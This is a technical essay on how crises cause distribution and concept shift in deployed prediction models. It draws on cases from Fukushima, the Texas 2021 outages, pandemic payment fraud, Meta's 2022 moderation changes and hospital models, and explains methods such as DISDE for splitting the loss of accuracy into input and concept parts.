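The water gauges in unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant are a physical example of a signal that stopped working. A gauge is a very simple predictive model, and these took a difference in pressure as input and converted it into a water level. The difference was between a pipe that held a standing column of water as a reference and a pipe connected to the water in the reactor. A smaller difference meant a higher water level in the reactor.

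After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, the vessel around the reactor heated up and water in the reference column evaporated. The lighter column reduced the pressure difference, so the gauge showed a high water level, as it was designed to do for a full reactor. According to TEPCO, the plant's operator, the reading rose to 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel at 00:30 on 12 March and stayed there until about 06:00. TEPCO later found that this was roughly the reading the gauge would give if the reference column had partly drained and the true water level was below the gauge's connection to the reactor. As the water in the reactor-side pipe evaporated too, the reading fell to 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel and stayed there.

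TEPCO calibrated the gauges in May and concluded that the fuel might have been completely uncovered. According to Power Magazine's *TEPCO: Most Fuel at Daiichi 1 Melted*, almost all the fuel melted roughly 15 hours after the earthquake, at about 06:00 on 12 March. The gauge had shown more than a metre of water above the fuel for the preceding five and a half hours.

The hidden variable here was the heat around the pipes. It could not be detected from any single reading, since 1.3 metres of water above the fuel is a reassuring value. The sequence of readings was more suspicious, because it is odd for a water level to stay constant for hours during an accident. A second gauge channel read about 0.80 metres lower. TEPCO suggests that this channel's longer piping held more water and so lost less of its reference level. Comparing the channels would have shown that at least one was wrong, but not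 the true water level, because evaporation affected both. Their average would also have been wrong.

Extreme cold can also disable the type of gauge whose false reading concealed an emergency at Fukushima. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC, describes power stations whose sensing lines hold a standing column of water. When the water froze, the lines sent false readings to the control systems. During the Texas emergency, one coal-fired unit that was producing 577 megawatts shut down because a frozen line falsely indicated a high water level in its steam drum.

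Payment fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic shows the same loss of meaning in ordinary business email. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a familiar company or colleague and asks the victim to send money to a new account or change the usual payment practice. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Take Advantage of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes fraudsters who posed as suppliers and cited the pandemic to explain why they wanted payment in an unusual way. In another FBI example, reported by Security Magazine, a financial institution received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive of a company with a transfer already scheduled. The sender asked for an earlier date and a different receiving account. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of Advance Fee and BEC Schemes Related to PPE* (2020) describes government agencies that wired money in advance to fraudulent sellers of protective equipment.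 One seller claimed to represent a business that the agency already dealt with.

The FBI told firms to watch for urgency, last-minute changes to account details and new requests for advance payment. Those are sensible warning signs in normal times, but in the spring of 2020 an honest supplier short of cash had reason to send emails with all three. The signs could therefore become less informative even if fraudsters used them as often as before. A novelty score might have reacted to the word "COVID-19", but honest people used it too. Hospital sepsis alerts had a similar problem, because COVID-19 causes fever, as sepsis does.

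These notices support the mechanism in the payment example but not its tenfold increase, because they describe how the fraud worked and not how common it was. The FBI had received more than 1,200 complaints about COVID-19 scams by 30 March 2020, but that figure covers many kinds of scam and can't be used to calculate what share of payment requests were fraudulent. The FBI's advice does fit the mechanism. It told firms to confirm a request using the vendor's contact details on file, not the telephone number in the email. A firm that calls the real vendor learns the outcome (whether the request is fraudulent), which it could not learn by reading a well-imitated email more closely.

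### When the rule for the right answer changes

A content filter has to predict whether a post breaks the rules. In March 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its rules twice within days. Before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its moderators would normally have removed a call for violence against Russians without question, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *Russian poem* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, explains that the company's rules generally protect a group such as "Russian soldiers" from violent speech because the group is defined by nationality as well as profession.

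On 10 March, Meta confirmed that it was temporarily allowing some violent speech, such as "death to the Russian invaders". Axios' *Facebook, Instagram loosen some hate speech restrictions amid Russian invasion* (2022) lists twelve countries where the exception applied, including Ukraine, Poland, Latvia and Russia. Credible calls for violence against Russian civilians remained banned. Users could also call for the death of the Russian or Belarusian president, unless the post named other targets or contained two signs of credibility, such as a location.

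By 13 March, Meta had narrowed the exception. Fortune (2022) quotes an internal post in which Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, limited it to Ukraine and to speech about the invasion. Meta also ruled out calls for the death of either president. The right decision on a post from a user in Poland saying "death to the Russian invaders" had gone from "remove" to "allow" and back to "remove", even though the wording was the same.

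A filter trained on older decisions would have kept removing such posts while the exception was in force, with the same confidence as before. The invasion presumably changed what people wrote about, so an input monitor may well have raised an alarm, but nothing in the posts could have shown that Meta had issued new guidance. Identical posts from Poland and France also required opposite decisions, and a filter that received only the text could not have told them apart.

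The hidden variable in this case was Meta's own decision, so the company had no need to detect it. It had to get the new rule to every filter and reviewer on the day the rule took effect. A bank is in much the same position when its government changes the law overnight, provided that someone tells the people who run the model. Once human reviewers knew the new rule, comparing their decisions with the filter's would also reveal the change. Fortune reported that the public was confused about what the exception allowed. If reviewers were confused too, their decisions would have been a poor standard for judging the filter for a few days.

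The reports establish that the rule changed, but neither they nor the *Russian poem* case gives error rates for Meta's filters. The case concerned a post from Latvia in April 2022 that compared the Russian army to the Nazis. Two human reviewers found that the post broke the rules, but Meta later reversed the decision. Meta told the Oversight Board that its special measures for Ukraine had played no part. The Board observed that a lack of contextual analysis is common when companies moderate content at scale. That lack makes a filter more vulnerable to a change of this kind.

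### When the same action has new consequences

Even a perfect prediction can lead to a harmful action if the crisis has changed what the action does. The electricity cuts in Texas in February 2021 are a partial example. During a severe cold spell, power stations failed faster than the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), could replace their output. When supply falls below demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

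ERCOT ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. The grid's frequency kept falling, and at one point operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of generation from disconnecting. Losing that generation could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. By 7 p.m. the cuts had reached 20,000 megawatts.

A power cut that disconnects a megawatt of demand normally brings the grid a megawatt closer to balance. But many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and plants that produce the gas need electricity. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect from cuts, so some cuts reduced the fuel supply of the power stations they were meant to help. ERCOT had not anticipated this, because it orders the cuts while other companies choose which lines to disconnect.

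Suppose a line serves 10 megawatts of demand, including a compressor whose gas supports 50 megawatts of generation. Cutting that line reduces demand by 10 megawatts at first, but the grid loses 50 megawatts of generation once the gas runs short. A forecast could predict the power shortage exactly without showing that cutting this line would make it worse.

Storm damage and deliberate cuts disconnected gas facilities at the same time, so it is unknown how much of the Texas shortage came from this loop. The evidence suggests that it was a minor part. Power loss from all causes, including storm damage, accounted for 23.5% of the fall in gas production, while freezing and other direct effects of the weather accounted for 58%. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before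 any cuts began. The loop took away part of the benefit of the cuts, but FERC's staff still judged them correct because the alternative might have been a total blackout.

A change in consequences can also reverse the right decision. In the payment system, let p be the probability that a request is fraudulent, L the loss if the firm approves a fraud, and c the cost of holding up a genuine supplier for a telephone check. If a check stops every fraud, holding the request is worthwhile when

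p × L > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (L + c)

Suppose L is €20,000 and a delay normally costs €200. The firm should then hold any request with more than a 1% chance of fraud. In a credit crunch, a supplier who waits a week for payment may miss its payroll, and the average cost of a delay might rise to €5,000, which would raise the threshold to 20%. Approving a request with a 5% chance of fraud has an expected cost of €1,000 in both cases. The expected cost of holding it rises from €190 to €4,750, so approving it becomes the cheaper choice.

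In this example, neither the emails nor their meaning has changed. Exactly 5% of such requests are fraudulent, as the model predicts. Input monitors raise no alert, and neither does an outcome monitor that compares predicted fraud with actual fraud, because the predictions are as accurate as before. The firm would find the damage only by recording what happens to suppliers whose payments it holds.

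This could count as concept shift if Y were a different outcome, such as "holding this payment did more good than harm". The choice of Y determines whether a change is visible in the model's accuracy, just as the choice of X determines whether it is visible in the inputs. Most firms choose the outcome that is easiest to record, and the consequences of an action often appear in someone else's records.

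### A worksheet for one system

To map a crisis onto a system, an analyst can first write down every input the system receives (including counts and times, if anyone records them), the exact outcome it predicts, and the action that follows. The analyst can then list each separate change the crisis would bring in its own row. A single label such as "pandemic" is too broad, because only some of the changes a pandemic brings may show up in the inputs.

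For each change, the table records whether it alters the inputs, whether it alters the right decision, and where an input monitor could detect it. The last column lists what else would leave the same trace, which shows how much an operator could learn from an alarm. If the only other thing that would leave that trace is an ordinary week, input monitors can't detect the change. Some changes matter much more than others, so it helps to add a rough estimate of the loss from each before comparing them.

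Here is the worksheet for the payment system in a lockdown, with a change of law added.

| What the crisis changes | Effect on the emails | Effect on the right decision | Where an input monitor could pick it up | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' staff work from home | New phrases and sending hours | None | Single emails, batches and timing | Fraudsters with a new style of writing |
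| More criminals imitate suppliers | More requests, worded as usual | Fraud share rises from 2% to 17% | Weekly count | A bank closes and honest suppliers move their accounts |
| Honest suppliers need money sooner | "Urgent" becomes common | "Urgent" is weaker evidence of fraud | Batches | More fraudsters who write "urgent" |
| The government bans payments to certain banks | None | Some genuine requests must now be refused | Nowhere | An ordinary week |
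| Delays start to put suppliers out of business | None | The firm should hold fewer requests | Nowhere | An ordinary week |

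## Measuring how much of a failure was concept shift

The worksheet shows which changes could reach the inputs, but the operator has to guess their sizes. The operator can measure how much worse the model did, and divide that loss between changed inputs and changed meaning, only after the outcomes of the crisis are known. Some methods try to estimate the loss sooner by reweighting old cases until they resemble the new inputs. But Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, who propose such a method in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), acknowledge that no reweighting will give reliable estimates if no single model could do well on both the old and the new data.

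### Why the order of the steps matters

Suppose the payment model handles requests from domestic and foreign suppliers. Before the crisis, 80% of requests are domestic, and the model is wrong on 5% of domestic requests and 15% of foreign ones. During the crisis, the domestic share falls to 50% and both error rates double, to 10% and 30%.

Old error: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

New error: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%

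An analyst can split the 13-point rise between the new mix and the higher error rates by changing one at a time, but the split depends on which is changed first. Changing the mix first brings the overall error to 10%, so the mix accounts for 3 points and the error rates for the other 10. Changing the error rates first brings it to 14%, so they account for 7 points and the mix for 6.

Both calculations are correct. They differ by 3 points because foreign requests became both more common and harder, and neither change alone would have produced those points. The analyst could assign the 3 points to either cause or split them equally, but there is no basis in the data for choosing among these options. A crisis can make this difference large. For example, a lockdown may bring a lender more applications from laid-off workers and also make those workers less likely to repay.

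The example also assumes that the type of supplier is the model's only input. Suppose the model also uses the payment amount and has always made more errors on large payments. If foreign suppliers now ask for larger payments, part of the increase in their error rate comes from a change in inputs. The analyst therefore needs to compare old and new cases that are alike on every input, but with dozens of inputs, hardly any two cases are.

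### Comparing errors on a shared mix of inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE (short for "distribution shift decomposition"). It compares the model's old and new errors on a *shared distribution*, an artificial mix of the inputs that were reasonably common in both periods. If p(x) is the frequency of input x in the old data and q(x) its frequency in the new data, its frequency in the shared distribution is proportional to

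p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only where p(x) and q(x) are both large. The two frequencies are very hard to estimate directly when there are many inputs, but a classifier can estimate the ratios the method requires.

1. Pool the old and new inputs and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that a case with input x is new.
2. Weight each old case by π(x) and each new case by 1 − π(x). Old cases that look new, and new cases that look old, then count the most, and both sets end up with the shared mix of inputs. (If the pool has unequal numbers of old and new cases, divide both weights by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is the new cases' share of the pool.)
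3. Compute the model's average error on the old data, the reweighted old data, the reweighted new data and the new data, in that order.
4. Subtract each of these errors from the next. The three differences add up to the whole loss.

The middle difference is the concept part. The inputs have the same mix on both sides, so only the relation between inputs and outcomes can have changed. The other two differences make up the input part. The first, between the old data and the reweighted old data, is large if the new period brought more of the inputs on which the model already did badly. The last, between the reweighted new data and the new data, is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

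In the two-group example, π is 0.5/1.3 = 0.38 for a domestic request and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for a foreign one. After weighting, both datasets are 68% domestic and 32% foreign requests. The four errors are 7%, 8.2%, 16.3% and 20%.

| Method | Input part (points) | Concept part (points) | Concept share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| Change the error rates first | 6 | 7 | 54% |
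| DISDE | 4.8 | 8.2 | 63% |

DISDE still requires choosing a shared distribution of inputs, somewhere between the old and the new, on which to compare error rates. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of this distribution and found that their conclusions changed little.

The result also depends on the quality of the classifier. Suppose it can't distinguish old requests from new ones and outputs 0.5 every time. All the weights are then equal, the four errors become 7%, 7%, 20% and 20%, and the method attributes the entire loss to concept shift. Under pure concept shift, even a perfect classifier would give the same result, because the old and new inputs would have the same distribution. An analyst who finds a concept share near 100% should therefore try a stronger classifier before accepting that figure.

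Cai and colleagues tested the method on drops in accuracy with known causes, using US census records to predict whether a person has a job. They trained a model on data from West Virginia that left out education, then applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and DISDE attributed much of the drop to concept shift. A new model that included education reached 70% accuracy in Maryland.

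They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. This time most of the loss was in the last difference, which covers inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely had too many young people, more of the loss was in the first difference, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. So the split helps an operator choose a remedy, and it requires only enough new outcomes to measure the model's error, far fewer than retraining would.

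### When old and new inputs hardly overlap

DISDE measures concept shift only on inputs that appear in both periods, and a severe crisis may leave few of those. Suppose foreign requests rise from 1% of the total to 90%. The model's error rate stays at 5% on domestic requests but rises from 5% to 45% on foreign ones, so the total error rate rises from 5% to 41%. At the old error rates, the new mix would have left the total at 5%. Yet DISDE attributes only 3.9 of the 36 added percentage points to concept shift and 32.1 to the change in inputs.

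This happens because the shared mix is 90% domestic, so the foreign requests barely affect the concept part. Their higher error appears in the last difference, which uses the new error rates in both terms. Cai and colleagues recommend collecting and labelling more of the new cases when that difference is large, which would be good advice here. But an analyst who took "input part" literally would wrongly conclude that foreign requests still meant what they used to.

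If there were no foreign requests before the crisis, there is no old relation between such requests and their outcomes to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails here, because the old relation can take any value where there were no old inputs. The paper proposes a definition based on optimal transport, which rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. It pairs new inputs mainly with nearby old ones and measures how much the outcomes differ within each pair.

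This definition gives an answer even when the old and new inputs don't overlap, but it can count differences that existed all along as concept shift. Suppose a lender's old applicants were all 25 and its new ones are all 60, and 60-year-olds have always repaid more often. The method has to pair 25-year-olds with 60-year-olds, so it counts the difference in repayment as concept shift, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

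### How much damage and how much visible change

Another way to divide a shift is to ask how much a case reveals about the period it came from. Let Z mark the period, "before" or "during". The mutual information I(Z;X,Y) is the number of bits that a case's input and outcome together reveal about Z, and it splits exactly:

I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

I(Z;X) measures the information the input alone gives about the period, Z, and it is zero when the mix of inputs stays the same. I(Z;Y|X) measures what the outcome adds once the input is known, and it is zero when the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Reddy and colleagues used these two quantities for the eight datasets in the previous section. The split avoids the problem of order because it averages over the pooled mix of both periods, but it depends on how much weight each period gets.

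In the first two-group example, with equal weight on each period, I(Z;X) is about 0.073 bits and I(Z;Y|X) is about 0.011 bits. Concept shift therefore accounts for about an eighth of the total information but between 54% and 77% of the added error.

The figures differ so much because the information split measures how different the two periods look, while DISDE measures how much worse the model did. An input monitor can measure only I(Z;X). In this example, it could detect the rise in foreign requests from 20% to 50% of the total, but on all three calculations most of the damage came from the change it couldn't detect. A failure that DISDE attributes entirely to concept shift may also come with a large, harmless change in the inputs, which would set off an alarm. So the concept share of a loss is not the probability that a monitor would miss the failure.

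### What the WhyShift benchmark found

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report the largest set of such measurements in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five tabular datasets, three from US census surveys and two on traffic. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on another, and used DISDE to divide the loss of accuracy. The table gives the seven comparisons they present in detail. The last column gives R², which measures, from 0 to 1, how well accuracy on the old data predicts accuracy on the new data across thousands of models.

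| Old data → new data | What the model predicts | Accuracy lost (points) | Concept share | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Whether a taxi ride takes over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Whether a person has moved house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
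| California → Oregon | Whether a road accident is severe | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Mostly young → mostly older Californians (simulated) | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues then looked at every pair that lost more than 8 points of accuracy. Concept shift caused over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them.

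The number of pairs behind these percentages is unclear. The main text says 169, but the appendix gives that as the number before Liu and colleagues removed pairs with smaller losses. The percentages don't fit a total of 169, since 147 pairs would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%, but they would fit 47, 94 or 141. The introduction gives a lower figure, 80%, for pairs in which concept shift was the main cause. All these figures support the claim that concept shift dominated the large losses, but the evidence doesn't justify a figure as precise as 87.2%. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a retitled revision from November 2024, still finds concept shift the most common kind, though its abstract gives no percentage.

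The R² column is a separate check on the split. If the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in both datasets, a model that learned it well from the old data should also do well on the new data. R² is highest in the two comparisons where DISDE found little or no concept shift, and at most 0.51 in the other five. So when concept shift is strong, accuracy on past data is a poor guide to which model will do best on new data.

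Another benchmark gave less discouraging results on this point. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 tasks in areas such as finance, education and healthcare, and found that models' accuracy on the new data was linearly related to their accuracy on the old data. Their losses in accuracy were related to label shift, which is a change in how common each outcome is. Concept shift may still have played a large role, because label shift usually involves concept shift too.

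In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that performance rarely declines evenly across groups, and that methods for explaining the average decline don't identify the groups that suffer most. Liu and colleagues looked for such groups by reweighting the old and new datasets to their shared distribution and fitting a model to each. They then found where the two models' predictions differed most. Between California and Puerto Rico, the gap was largest among college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random cases from Puerto Rico.

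### From places to crises

WhyShift is weaker evidence about crises than its headline figure suggests, mainly because 166 of the 169 pairs compare places. California and Puerto Rico differ in language, wages and the cost of living, and those differences built up over generations, whereas a crisis changes conditions for the same population within weeks. A crisis will hardly change some of the things that differ between places, such as the main language, but it may change others, such as the demand for taxis, by more than they differ between two cities.

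The three remaining pairs compare New York in 2010 with New York in 2014, 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues report that input shift was prominent only in shifts over time. In the 2017 comparison, concept shift accounted for 13% of a 6.4-point loss, or about 0.8 points. Changes over time may therefore be mostly visible in the inputs, but a comparison of two surveys seven years apart is weak evidence about a sudden shock. The 2021 data come from the pandemic, but the detailed results cover only 2017.

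The choice of pairs also affects the measured share of concept shift. If concept shift tends to cause larger losses than input shift, keeping only losses above 8 points will raise its share. That cutoff excludes New York in 2017. Liu and colleagues partly address this with a wider set of 22 settings and a cutoff of 5 points, where concept shift was still prevalent. The pairs are also not independent. 150 of them start from one of three states, each compared with the other 50 places in its dataset, so an unusual feature of California could affect 50 results.

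The benchmark shows that large failures of tabular models can come mostly from concept shift, even when nobody designed the data to produce that result. It doesn't give a percentage that an operator could apply to the next pandemic or bank run.

### Are images and text safer?

Liu and colleagues conjecture that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out things that affect the outcome. In California and Puerto Rico, for example, one missing feature was how well a person speaks English. Images and text often contain most of what is needed to find the right answer, so strong concept shift should be less likely there unless the labels are unreliable.

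Cai and colleagues' experiment with satellite images gives this some support. They studied a model that classifies land use, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary classifier, more of the loss was attributed to changes in the inputs than to concept shift.

They then tried DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that are useful for the task but make old and new images hard to tell apart. The input part of the loss shrank, as intended, but the concept part grew, and the model did no better on the new images. One likely reason is that the network discarded details in the images that helped to determine the right answer, so the same features could now stand for different kinds of land use. A monitor tracking those features would have had less change to detect, even though the model was no more accurate.

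*OoD Bench* (2022) divides the shifts in image datasets into diversity shift, where new kinds of images appear, and correlation shift, where the link between visible features and labels changes. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which researchers tied colour to the label, is an example of correlation shift.

The conjecture fits image benchmarks well partly because someone usually labels each picture by looking at it, so the answer has to be in the picture. Many deployed models instead predict an event, or apply a rule that someone else can change. If a competent person who doesn't know the date or the news could find the right answer from the input alone, a crisis is unlikely to change that answer.

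Translating a letter and deciding whether a satellite image shows a road both pass this test. Deciding whether Meta allowed a post that said "death to the Russian invaders" fails it, because the answer depended on the country and the day. Tasks that use X-rays can pass or fail. A radiologist can see on an X-ray whether a lung contains fluid, but whether the patient will survive the month also depends on how many beds and ventilators the hospital has left.

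The important factor is whether the input contains enough information to determine the answer. Text can lack that information just as a table can, for example when a fraudulent email reads exactly like a genuine one.

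## Checking against the pandemic in hospitals, shops and power grids

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic changed conditions for many deployed models at once. Hospitals cancelled operations, shoppers emptied shelves, offices closed, and few models had been trained on data from anything similar. Enough records exist for some of these models to check whether the inputs changed, whether an input monitor raised an alarm (or would have), and whether the predictions got worse.

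### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan paused these alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many.

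*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and included at most one per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
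| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

This rise is partly because the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed healthier patients from the count. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to only 14.4%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual, or whom the model scored as sicker.

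Alerts are model outputs, so an input monitor could have tracked them. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. It left that range one week after the first case. For a hospital following the average, that would have been at least a week before Michigan's pause. The raw number of alerts did not become unusual until the following week. The population stability index, applied to the share of patients with an alert, would not have raised an alarm at all. It reaches about 0.14 even in the last row, below the conventional alarm level of 0.2.

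In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) described a change in the meaning of an input as well, writing that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". As an invented example, suppose a hospital usually has 100 patients with a fever, 30 of whom have bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 brings 100 more, 5 of whom have it. The share of fever patients with bacterial sepsis falls from 30% to 17.5%, but the number of fever patients also doubles, so the concept shift comes with a large visible change in the inputs.

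This account is plausible, and one of its authors chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. But the letter gives no accuracy figures, and Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. The two sources are also not independent, because Karandeep Singh is an author of both. The answer also depends on how Y is defined, because a patient with severe COVID-19 can have sepsis caused by a virus. Many of the extra alerts may have been right if Y is "sepsis of any kind", but many were probably wrong if Y is "bacterial sepsis".

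Wong and colleagues add that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so even an accurate alert might have led to the wrong treatment. That would be a case of changed consequences. A high number of alerts is poor evidence of concept shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays, found a high alert burden and many false positives in the model's second version too.

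### A drift alarm without a loss of accuracy

Chest X-rays changed during the pandemic in ways radiologists could see. Cloudy patches in both lungs, once uncommon, became frequent, and patients with other diseases stayed at home. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a monitor would detect this change, using 239,235 X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The monitored model detects 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia.

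Their most sensitive monitor worked as follows.

1. One network compresses each image into 512 numbers, and the classifier supplies 14 more, one for each finding.
2. The monitor draws 500 images from a recent period of 30 days and 500 from an earlier one, with a gap of 30 days between them.
3. It compares the two sets with maximum mean discrepancy, one of the batch tests from the first section.

The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

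Some of the delay came from the crisis itself, because so few patients came in early on that Kore and colleagues sometimes had to widen the 30-day window to find 500 images. A larger sample would have made the test more sensitive but would have lengthened the delay. In a separate experiment, they replaced part of a batch with extra male patients. The p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the extra men made up 40% of the batch. The hospitals in the study took about a month to produce 4,000 usable images, and a small clinic might need much longer. COVID-19 set off the test with only 500 images, so it must have changed the X-rays far more than the extra men did.

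The steady AUROC fits the previous section's rule that a crisis is unlikely to change the correct answer if a competent person could find it from the input alone. Software extracted the correct labels from radiologists' reports, and a radiologist can recognize a cloudy lung in any year. So this was mostly a harmless change in inputs, and some findings also became more common. However, Kore and colleagues found that an average over 14 findings can hide changes in individual ones, and the software that read the reports may have drifted too.

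Predicting death is harder, because the outcome isn't in the record when the model makes its prediction. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied 143,049 patients in seven Toronto-area hospitals. Every 24 hours, their model used laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data to estimate whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their monitor compared the model's outputs across periods without using outcomes.

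It found no shift when it compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years. But with a rolling 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months of data can hide a few unusual weeks, so detecting the shift depended on the length of the window.

Subasri and colleagues call the shifts they detected "harmful", which is consistent with the proof that inputs can't reveal concept shift. Their monitor detected covariate shift, label shift, or a concept shift that also altered the inputs, and it couldn't distinguish between them. The researchers learned that the shifts were harmful by checking the predictions against deaths afterwards.

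One of their older examples shows what the monitor may miss. In February 2015 two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. According to Finlayson and colleagues, this kind of upgrade changes how doctors should interpret a detectable level. The monitor found no shift, though at another hospital it did detect changes in how many tests doctors ordered for two other substances. This doesn't prove that the monitor missed a failure, because troponin may have mattered too little among the model's 91 inputs for the upgrade to worsen its predictions.

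Subasri and colleagues also updated the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, and report that this raised AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44. That figure is hard to accept because AUROC can't exceed 1. The model without updates would have had to score 0.56 or less, at best barely better than chance, and the study describes no such collapse. It is more believable that the updates helped than that they helped this much. The updates also used recent deaths, so the improvement doesn't show that inputs alone were enough.

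### Surgical deaths in Munich

At a university hospital in Munich, the inputs changed and the predictions got worse in the same weeks. In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) trained 269 models on data from 102,666 operations from June 2014 to December 2019. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, using information available before surgery.

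Between January–March and April–May 2020, the models' average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell from 0.22 to 0.07. AUPR is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all alarm thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.01 here because about 1% of patients died in each period. Giving recent data more weight, training only on the last six months and rescaling the inputs all failed to prevent the fall.

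The evidence is weaker than the number of models (269) implies, because all of them were tested on the same patients who died in April and May, and there were only 22. If a few of those deaths were unusually hard to predict, all the models would have done worse. The study's very small p-values come from comparing models, so we can infer little from them about how the result would change with different patients.

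*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) gives intervals that do reflect the number of patients. For a model trained on earlier operations at the same hospital, AUROC fell from 0.951 (0.941 to 0.962) to 0.914 (0.871 to 0.957). These intervals overlap, so the fall could be partly chance.

The evidence for the increase in false alarms is stronger, because it comes from the 2,229 patients who survived. At the same threshold, the model wrongly flagged 7.3% of survivors before the pandemic and 10.6% in the first wave. It still flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died in the first wave, a slightly higher share than usual. The share of all patients flagged therefore rose from about 7.8% to 11.3%, which an output monitor could have tracked, as with the sepsis alerts. Kagerbauer and colleagues warn that such false alarms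 could fill high-dependency beds when a hospital has none to spare.

They think covariate shift was the main cause but also see a sign of concept shift, because the best models before the pandemic and the best models during it mostly relied on different inputs. With only 22 deaths, though, luck partly determined which of the 269 models did best.

The later periods provide better evidence. Emergencies rose from 18.0% of admissions before the pandemic to 22.8% in the first wave, then fell to 18.3% in the summer. In the second wave, from October 2020 to May 2021, they made up 19.1%. Andonov and colleagues' model recovered to an AUROC of 0.931 in the summer and 0.944 in the second wave. So the virus returned without disrupting surgery as much, and the predictions remained accurate. This suggests that the mix of patients was the main cause, although the hospital had also had months to adapt its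 care.

An input monitor would have raised an alarm in the first wave, but perhaps not for the right reason. Anaesthetists grade patients' health from 1 to 5. Grade 3, severe illness, accounted for 19.6% of graded patients in 2014–2019, 25.2% in January–March 2020 and 26.2% in April–May. Most of the change came before the first wave, while the models were still doing well, so a monitor that used 2014–2019 as its reference would probably have raised an alarm then too. Kagerbauer and colleagues report no significant change in these grades before the pandemic (p = 1), but a gap of that size among about 4,000 graded patients should have been clearly significant.

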